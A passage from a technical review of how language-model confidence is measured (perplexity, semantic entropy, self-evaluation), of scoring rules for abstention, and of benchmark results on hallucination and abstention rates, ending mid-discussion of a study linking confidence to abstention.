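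Rarity does make some tasks harder, which is probably why a weak correlation keeps appearing. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher. Decoding follows a fixed rule, so the message's content should not matter, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the result was probable English text and 13% when it was improbable. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found the same tendency in OpenAI's o1, which also used more tokens on the improbable cases. Performance in these experiments depended on the probability of the correct output. Someone who doesn't know the answer can't compute that probability, and the perplexity of the question is a poor substitute for it.

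Input perplexity also misses questions that are hard because they can be read in two ways. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) compared ambiguous Chinese sentences with versions whose context made the meaning clear. Adding context lowered perplexity whether or not it removed the ambiguity. When the two versions were of similar length, their perplexities did not differ significantly.

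If input perplexity measures knowledge, a model that knows more should have lower perplexity on the same questions, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) found almost identical values for the Llama-2 base models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, while *R-Tuning* reports that perplexity on questions falls as models get larger.

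Very high perplexity may still be a useful sign of difficulty. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), most perplexity values fell in the same range for easy and hard questions, but the hard ones had more very high outliers. A warning triggered only by these outliers would miss most of the hard questions.

### The perplexity of the answer

Answer perplexity should detect errors better than input perplexity because it scores the text that might be wrong. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.655 for the perplexity of Qwen-14B's answers, compared with 0.540 for the perplexity of the questions. Even at the higher AUROC, a threshold on perplexity would still miss many errors.

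One limitation of perplexity is that it averages over tokens, so a single guess can produce the same score as milder doubt throughout. Suppose one answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has four tokens at 0.52 each. Both have a perplexity of about 1.92. The first answer might be routine phrasing followed by a guessed name. In the second, the model may only have been unsure how to phrase something it knew.

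Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them doesn't help here, since both products are about 0.073. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares several ways to score a single factual claim within a longer response, including the product, the perplexity and the highest entropy at any one token of the claim. A rule based on the least certain token would flag the guessed name. It could also raise false alarms, because a model may spread its probability across several words that would do equally well.

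In longer texts, low perplexity mostly indicates fluency. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) had models write about scientific topics from Wikipedia and scored the texts with FactScore, the share of a text's claims that a reference source supports. Several texts with low perplexity had low FactScores, and some with high perplexity had high ones. The paper also tested models fine-tuned with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can retain about any one training example. These models were less factual than the ordinary model, even though their text often had lower perplexity.

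Repetition lowers perplexity too. In a handful of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the two continuations with the lowest perplexity were one that kept repeating itself and one written in very simple language. A well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

Averaging keeps long answers from looking worse merely because they are long, but short texts can still have higher perplexity because their words have less context before them on average.

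Whether correcting for length helps depends on the task. On GSM8K, the plain product of token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.685, slightly better than perplexity's 0.655. This is probably because harder problems need longer solutions, so length carries some information about error, and averaging discards it.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, found the reverse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. For Google's PaLM-2 Large, the product of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.398, so wrong answers usually had higher probability than right ones. Averaging the log-probabilities over the answer's length, which gives the same ranking as perplexity, raised the AUROC to 0.501, or chance.

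TruthfulQA is a hard test for perplexity. One question asks what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, and a common false answer is that the seeds grow in the stomach. A model trained on many repetitions of this claim can give it high probability, so low perplexity may reflect how often people repeat a claim. Answer perplexity may still be useful on arithmetic or ordinary trivia, because its usefulness depends on why the model makes mistakes.

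### Semantic entropy

A model can also look uncertain because it can word the same answer in several ways. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species* and gives "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.4, "Darwin" 0.3, "It was Darwin" 0.2 and "Alfred Russel Wallace" 0.1. The three answers that name Darwin have a total probability of 0.9.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, corrects for this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The software samples several responses to the same question, and a separate classifier judges whether one response follows from another. Responses that follow from each other go into the same group. The software adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy of the totals:

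$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k, \qquad P_k = \sum_{z \in C_k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C_k$ is a group of responses with the same meaning, and $P_k$ is the group's total probability, rescaled so that the totals sum to 1. In the Darwin example, the entropy over the four strings is 1.28, which corresponds to about 3.6 equally likely options. The semantic entropy is 0.33, or about 1.4 options. If the four responses had named four different people, the entropy over the strings would still be 1.28, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.28 as well.

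The method uses the same idea as calibration over meanings, but it measures the spread across all the groups instead of only the size of the largest. Like any score based on agreement, it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

Later results for semantic entropy are mixed. When Chen and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.600, below the 0.655 for the perplexity of a single answer, and it took about 152 seconds per question instead of 10. But in experiments by Zollo and colleagues, which used different models and datasets, a closely related measure, agreement across sampled responses, worked much better than token probabilities.

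The difference may arise because short final answers are easier for the software to match than worked solutions, which contain many statements. Two solutions can reach the same number by different steps, so a classifier may put them in separate groups and overstate the model's uncertainty. Ren and colleagues similarly note that repetition is hard to measure in long free-form answers, and they chose a different approach for that reason.

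### Turning an open answer into a choice

The probability of an option letter is often a better measure of confidence than the probability of a whole response, so Ren and colleagues turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. They sampled four answers from the model at a temperature of 1, removed duplicates, labelled the rest with letters and asked the model which was correct. They then selected the answer whose letter had the highest probability.

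This works for picking an answer but measures confidence poorly. If two of the sampled answers are true, they share the probability, and the model looks unsure of both. If all are false, the model still has to choose one and may do so with high confidence. Adding a "None of the above" option deals with the second problem, because its probability indicates how likely it is that every sampled answer is wrong.

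Another version scores each proposed answer with a yes-or-no question, much like P(True). The score then doesn't depend on which other answers happened to be in the sample. A hybrid method uses the multiple-choice question to select an answer and the yes-or-no question to score it, then subtracts the probability of "None of the above". The AUROC values for the main methods were:

| Confidence score | PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, TL;DR |
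|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.398 | 0.405 | 0.498 |
| Average over length (equivalent to perplexity) | 0.501 | 0.421 | 0.532 |
| Multiple choice | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Multiple choice with "None of the above" | 0.726 | not available | 0.495 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.738 | 0.485 | 0.523 |
| Hybrid with "None of the above" | 0.753 | not available | 0.521 |

The improvement is large for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA. The model often assigned a high probability to a false answer when writing it, then a low probability to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. So a model's probabilities can indicate an error even when the answer's perplexity does not.

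The results in the other columns are much less encouraging. With GPT-3, the yes-or-no question remained slightly below chance. On TL;DR, which tests summaries of Reddit posts, no method in the table did better than the average over length. Summaries vary in quality by degrees, which makes them harder to judge than factual claims. The labels were also noisy, since they came from a reward model that predicted human ratings with only 71% accuracy.

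Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. Each method chose its own answer from the four samples, so the scores do not all refer to the same answers. And the yes-or-no prompt for TruthfulQA asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a low score could reflect something other than doubt about the facts. Self-evaluation also needs one or two more passes through the model for every question.

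### Whether the decisive words change perplexity

Even when a right answer has lower perplexity than a wrong one, the difference may not come from the words that make the answer right. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in only one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A correct prompt labels the first sentence as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical, and an incorrect prompt swaps the sentences but leaves the labels in place.

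The researchers counted a model as accurate when it gave the correct prompt lower perplexity. They then measured how much of the change in token-level perplexity came from the pivotal words, such as "herself" and "himself". They tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on grammar, ambiguity, stereotypes, and whether a sentence used a living thing where it needed one.

The pivotal words mattered more than typical words, but they rarely explained the whole change. After adjustment for a typical token's contribution, they explained at most about half of the change on the two grammar tasks and the stereotype task. They sometimes explained all of it on the ambiguity task. A model's accuracy on a task did not correlate with the share that the pivotal words explained, so high accuracy did not indicate that these words were responsible for the change.

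Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected linguistic ones. That is possible, but changing one word can also legitimately change the probabilities of the words after it. After "Amanda was respected by some picture", a reader might well expect a continuation such as "editors", which makes a full stop less likely. Full stops accounted for a small part of the change in several models.

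The measure also has limits. In a control task, a real word replaced one word in a list of nonsense words, so nearly all the change should have come from that word. The adjusted share was only about 0.6, which makes a share of one half on the other tasks less surprising. The measure uses the inverse of each token's probability without taking logarithms, so a few very improbable tokens can dominate the total. When a probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the measure changes by 900, but when it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the measure changes by only 18, although both are tenfold drops.

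### Confident errors

Veličković and colleagues prove that language models can make errors that barely raise perplexity. In their example, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must copy the string. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with common methods of encoding token positions. It assumes that the model always outputs its most probable symbol, and that it correctly copies every prefix of some infinitely long string, assigning each correct bit a probability of at least $1-g$.

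Given these assumptions, for every sufficiently large length $N$ there is another string of $N$ bits that the model copies wrongly, even though the log-perplexity of the correct copy is below

$$-\log(1-g) + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, provided that $N$ is large enough. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, so its minimum is 0. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, $g$ is 0, and the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings approaches 0 as they get longer.

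The proof uses an earlier result that these models give almost the same output probabilities for two long inputs that end in the same symbol and differ in only a tiny fraction of positions. Flipping one bit of a long string that the model copies correctly therefore hardly changes its probabilities, so it still outputs the original string, which is now wrong in one place. The correct bit at that place has low probability, but this has little effect on perplexity, which averages the penalty over all $N$ bits.

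Suppose the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.001 at the bit it flips and 0.999 at every other bit. The perplexity of the correct copy is then about 2.0 for a string of 10 bits and about 1.008 for a string of 1,000 bits, although the model's copy is wrong in both cases.

To test this, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to copy strings and also tested Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared a string of all 0s with one that ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the small model's output probabilities and perplexities for the two inputs became more alike, and its probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its response too early, but they followed the same trend.

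The theorem guarantees only that such strings exist and gives no estimate of how often a model will receive one. It applies to long inputs that differ in small but important details, so a contract with one changed digit would be a closer everyday parallel than a trivia question.

Averaging is not the only cause of trouble, so the paper also considers a model that makes a single yes-or-no prediction on each question. If the model has accuracy $a$ and the same confidence $1-g$ every time, its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

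$$L = -a\log(1-g) - (1-a)\log g$$

The left-hand term comes from the questions the model answers correctly, and the other from those it gets wrong, where it gave the correct answer a probability of only $g$. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.70 has a log-perplexity of 0.61. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.99 has a worse log-perplexity, 0.93, although it is right more often. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 0.87 to match the first model's log-perplexity.

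The reverse can happen with a model that is too cautious. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.60 has a log-perplexity of 0.55, while one with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.80 has a log-perplexity of 0.50, so the less accurate model looks better. In both comparisons, the calibrated model has the lower perplexity. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable way to compare models when one needs trustworthy probabilities, but it is misleading when one only needs the most right answers.

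The paper is mainly about this problem of choosing between models. To see how often it arises, the researchers saved a small Transformer at many points in its training on parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On strings of familiar length, log-perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the model's score, so lower perplexity reliably indicated a better version. On much longer strings, the correlation became positive.

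How researchers score a test also affects how well perplexity appears to predict accuracy. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that the two correlate with a strength of 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the sentence ending with the best score over all its tokens. Perplexity and accuracy partly measure the same thing there. The correlation was 0.20 on BoolQ, where only one yes-or-no token counts, and 0.45 on WinoGrande, whose designers removed questions that a model could answer from surface patterns in the wording.

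Results about choosing models do not transfer directly to individual answers, because the formula for $L$ uses the probability of the correct answer rather than that of the answer the model gave. In the formula's simplified setting, the model's own answer has probability $1-g$ whether it is right or wrong. If that probability is 0.99, the answer perplexity is always about 1.01, and its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5.

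The copying theorem carries over more directly. When the model miscopies the altered string, it outputs the original one and gives each bit nearly the same high probability as before. Because no token in this wrong answer has a low probability, its perplexity is low for any sufficiently long string. Averaging isn't hiding an unlikely token, so a rule based only on the least certain token would also miss the mistake.

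## When a model should abstain, and how often models do

Whether a model should answer depends on the consequences of an error as well as on the model's confidence, even when that confidence is perfectly calibrated. A pharmacist who guesses a dose at 90% confidence could do serious harm, while a player in a pub quiz loses nothing by guessing at 40%. Most tests of language models are scored like the quiz, with no greater penalty for a wrong answer than for no answer.

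### The scoring rule

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. At a confidence of 0.7, the expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, the same guess has an expected score of 0.7 and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess.

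| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.7 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.70 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.40 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | Abstain |

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 he analysed how errors trade off against rejections. In his version, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and $d$ for a rejection, and the machine should reject a character when the highest probability it assigns to any reading is below $1-d$. Setting $d$ to $1-t$ gives the threshold above. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejections.

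That condition matters because language models are often overconfident. A model that reports 85% confidence but is right only 60% of the time would answer at a threshold of 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### Risk and coverage

Engineers often can't quantify how bad an error is, so they compare confidence scores at every possible threshold. A risk-coverage curve plots coverage (the share of questions the model answers) against risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

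A model gives ten answers, and when they are sorted from most to least confident, the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. Answering only the top four gives a coverage of 40% and a risk of zero. At 50% coverage the risk is 20%, at 70% it falls to 14%, and at full coverage it is 30%. A perfect confidence score would have ranked the three errors last and kept the risk at zero up to 70% coverage. With a useless score, the risk would be about 30% wherever the engineer set the threshold.

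Like AUROC, the curve uses only the order of the confidence values, but unlike AUROC, it also reflects the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time has a risk of about 5% at any coverage, even if its confidence values are random. For many purposes, it would be a better choice than a less accurate model with informative confidence.

A model that decides for itself when to abstain produces a single point on this graph. To get more, an experimenter has to change the instructions, for instance by announcing a different penalty, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

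### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention is a form of selective prediction that sets the threshold so as to guarantee a maximum error rate. An engineer collects $n$ questions with known answers and chooses a tolerable error rate $\alpha$. For each threshold $\lambda$, she counts the questions that the model would answer wrongly with a confidence of at least $\lambda$. Calling this count $k(\lambda)$, she picks the lowest threshold for which

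$$\frac{k(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 questions and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for a possible error on the next question.

The method guarantees that the probability of a wrong answer to a new question is at most $\alpha$, averaged over the random choice of the labelled questions and the new one. This holds even if the confidence score is badly calibrated, but a poor score makes the model abstain more often. For example, if a model is wrong 30% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, it must withhold about five-sixths of its answers to keep wrong answers to 5% of all questions.

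The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. If it answers a fifth of them, a quarter of its answers can be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The 5% is also an average over topics. An error rate of 2% on common topics and 30% on rare ones would meet the guarantee if a tenth of the questions were on rare topics.

The guarantee requires the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one stream of user questions meet this condition. If users turn to a new subject or language, the condition fails and the true error rate may be well above $\alpha$. Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal abstention to language models in 2024, using agreement among a model's sampled answers as the confidence score.

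### Why pretraining produces errors

Selective prediction uses a rule outside the model to decide when it should answer, but a chatbot could also learn to apply such a rule itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models so often guess instead. The explanation has two independent parts: pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none, and the tests that developers use then reward guessing.

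The argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task, which is judging whether a plausible text is valid or false. The test material is half valid text and half errors chosen at random. A language model can act as the judge if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model's probability for it exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. A model that misjudges a false text gives it a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes generate that text. A valid text that it misjudges has too low a probability, and the missing probability has to go somewhere else. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound:

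$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of generated texts that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of texts the model misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own output exceeds the probability threshold and how often training text does. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small because a large gap would leave an easy way to lower the training loss, which is much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibration over meanings. But $\delta$ is measured at a single threshold, so a model can have a small $\delta$ and a large expected calibration error.

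Some facts follow no pattern, and a model that never saw them can't tell the true version from the false ones. To estimate how many such facts there are, the paper uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

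The exact theorem subtracts several corrections from that 20%, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With 100 million examples, this correction is about 0.015 and hardly matters. With 10,000, it is 0.90, so the theorem no longer implies anything. The theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of nationality, for example, because a person's name often suggests it.

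Other errors arise because the model is too weak for the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. This is consistent with the bound because the system wouldn't reproduce the distribution of its training text, so $\delta$ would be large. Post-training could therefore remove the errors in principle.

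### Why tests reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucinations persist after post-training because of how developers measure progress. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine mark each response or requirement as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions an abstention may still score lower than a fair response that contains a false statement.

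On a right-or-wrong test, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. If developers tune their models to do well on these tests, the models will learn to guess. Adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not change this much, because the main leaderboards would still penalise every abstention.

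The paper proposes stating a threshold $t$ and its penalty in the instructions of existing tests, including widely used ones such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. (It lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) When the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. Stating the threshold lets the same model answer more or less cautiously as the instructions require, and examiners can check this by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds.

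### Two models with similar accuracy

A comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, shows how much accuracy can conceal. It uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains, another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and about 3% of the questions have faulty or disputed answers. The models are o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists as its successor. The last three rows follow from the published rates:

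| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, $t$ = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, $t$ = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

The older model had slightly higher accuracy than its successor, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it guessed on almost every question that the newer model left unanswered.

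The newer model still answers too often under either penalty. It scored −4, but would have scored zero by abstaining on every question. Fewer than half of its answers were right, so even at a threshold of 0.5 it should have abstained on many of the questions it answered.

### Replies to the argument

The comparison also counts against the claim about leaderboards. OpenAI released a model that abstains on half the questions in a well-known test and accepted a two-point loss in accuracy on it, so leaderboards evidently don't determine what developers build. They may still slow the shift towards models that abstain.

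Guessing raises scores on right-or-wrong tests, but models learn from training rewards rather than directly from test scores, and those rewards may favour guessing for other reasons. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about scoring but adds another cause: human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn the same preference. If that effect is large, new scoring rules on public tests would fix only part of the problem.

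Rewards probably affect when models abstain, whatever their source. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

Better incentives also don't give a model information it lacks. Penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, and many token-probability scores separate the two poorly.

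Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out hedged answers and requests for clarification. They also acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguous questions, where the right answer depends on what the user meant.

### Questions without an answer

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday may still guess it correctly, but some questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, no amount of medical knowledge is enough to work out how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram if the question omits the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise such questions.

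They reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a benchmark of 20, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. Some unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. In others, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the accompanying text lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. For three of the datasets, they took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

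A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention. A response counted if it admitted ignorance, added caveats, pointed out a flaw in the question or answered only part of it. The model's judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Its errors could explain small differences between models, but probably not the largest gaps between datasets.

The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

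Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model did best on every dataset. Average recall was about the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models abstained more on the mathematics problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

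Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, had 24% lower abstention recall on average than the instruction-tuned models they were made from. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning training had improved accuracy. When a problem lacked information, the models often invented it and then solved the problem.

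Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released a version from each stage of post-training, which made it possible to compare the stages. Tuning on example responses and then on preferences raised recall for most kinds of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to answer even when a question has no answer, which fits the incentives Kalai and colleagues describe.

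But recall on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during tuning on example responses, which involves no right-or-wrong scoring. The researchers suggest that the training examples included too few such questions. If so, changing how tests score abstention would not be enough, and developers would also need to train models on more examples where abstaining is the right response.

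Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, also helped. The prompt described when a model should not give a definite answer, and it raised recall for ordinary and reasoning models with little loss of precision. At least some of the failures therefore came from default behaviour rather than a lack of ability, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can make up for weak reasoning about uncertainty.

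### Frontier models in 2026

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Because these questions have known answers, the ones a model leaves unanswered mostly reflect gaps in its knowledge, unlike those in AbstentionBench.

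Artificial Analysis (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5. The total, called the index, runs from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three models scored above zero.

Scores rose quickly after that. By April 2026 the leading score was 33, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, then led with 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54 on the new version, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

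These totals combine knowledge with willingness to abstain. The company also publishes accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Any two of the three figures are enough to work out roughly how often a model left a question unanswered or answered it only in part. The table applies this to results from Artificial Analysis for April 2026 and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

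| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, original version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions differed somewhat between the two versions and version 1.1 is harder, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* likewise notes that GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than its competitors at the time but abstained less often when it lacked the answer.

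The penalty for errors greatly affects how models compare. With 1 point off for each error, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 54 to 46. With 3 points off, the same responses would give Gemini about 45 and Claude about 2. The second comparison may be unfair to Claude, which might abstain more if its instructions stated the higher penalty. Published abstention rates describe a model's behaviour under one set of instructions, so they can't be used to infer the threshold it would use under another.

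*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports similar results for another Claude model. In Anthropic's own test, the model had to answer difficult factual questions without searching the web. It answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. When it didn't know the answer, it was about twice as likely to give a wrong one as to say it was unsure.

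A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, since a model can achieve one by hardly ever answering. Before the October revision, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. With about a billion parameters, this model can probably answer far fewer questions correctly than the leading models can, but it almost never gave a wrong answer to a question it couldn't get right. The rate doesn't measure how many questions it declined but could have answered correctly.

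## Whether low confidence leads a model to abstain

Published abstention rates show how often a model declines to answer, but not whether it declines when its confidence is low. The most direct test is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), by Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues at Google DeepMind. They found that models abstain more when their confidence is low, and that changing a confidence-related signal inside one model changed how often it abstained. But confidence explained only a modest part of the decision to abstain, and they measured it as the probability of a multiple-choice option, not as the perplexity of a question or a written answer.

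### Confidence with no option to abstain

In the first of four phases, the models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, which the team had converted to multiple choice with four options. A smaller language model wrote the wrong options, one of which was always unrelated to the question. For example, the options for a question about who won an engineering award in 2010 were three people and "Golden Gate". The main results are for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion.

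The models had to choose one of the four options. The team recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it with temperature scaling, using another 1,000 questions. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time and needed a temperature of 4.1, so its raw probabilities were far too high. The paper's main text gives an AUROC of 0.90 for the corrected confidence, but its supplement gives 0.75 on the 1,000 test questions. The lower figure is probably the better guide because it comes from the questions on which the team later measured abstention.

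### Free abstention

The second phase used the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions, and answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly. The team then fitted a logistic curve, which predicts the probability of abstaining in phase two from the confidence $c$ in phase one:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(4.87\,(c - c_{50})\bigr)}$$

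Here 4.87 is the steepness of the curve (the fitted slope is −4.87, because abstention falls as confidence rises), and $c_{50}$ is the indifference point, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. The paper estimates it at about 0.77 for GPT-4o. With that value, the chance that GPT-4o abstains is 70% at a confidence of 0.6 and 35% at 0.9.

The position of the curve is less certain than its slope. The supplement's fit for confidence alone has an indifference point of 56%, which would make the two chances 46% and 16%. The 77% figure appears to come from a model with more predictors. GPT-4o's corrected confidence must have averaged close to its accuracy of 64%, so its abstention rate of 56.6% suggests an indifference point of about 70%, between the 56% and 77% figures. In every version, raising confidence by 10 percentage points near the middle of the curve lowers the chance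 of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

Predicting GPT-4o's abstentions from confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no improvement over assuming a constant abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Confidence was therefore informative, but it left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained.

Other factors predicted abstention much less well than confidence did. The team tested the difficulty of each question, how closely Wikipedia summaries matched it, and ten numbers summarising its wording and topic. None had a pseudo-R² above 0.019 on its own. In a model with all the predictors, a change of one standard deviation in confidence had about ten times the effect of the same change in any other predictor. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was simply abstaining on certain topics, although the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the embeddings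 they came from.

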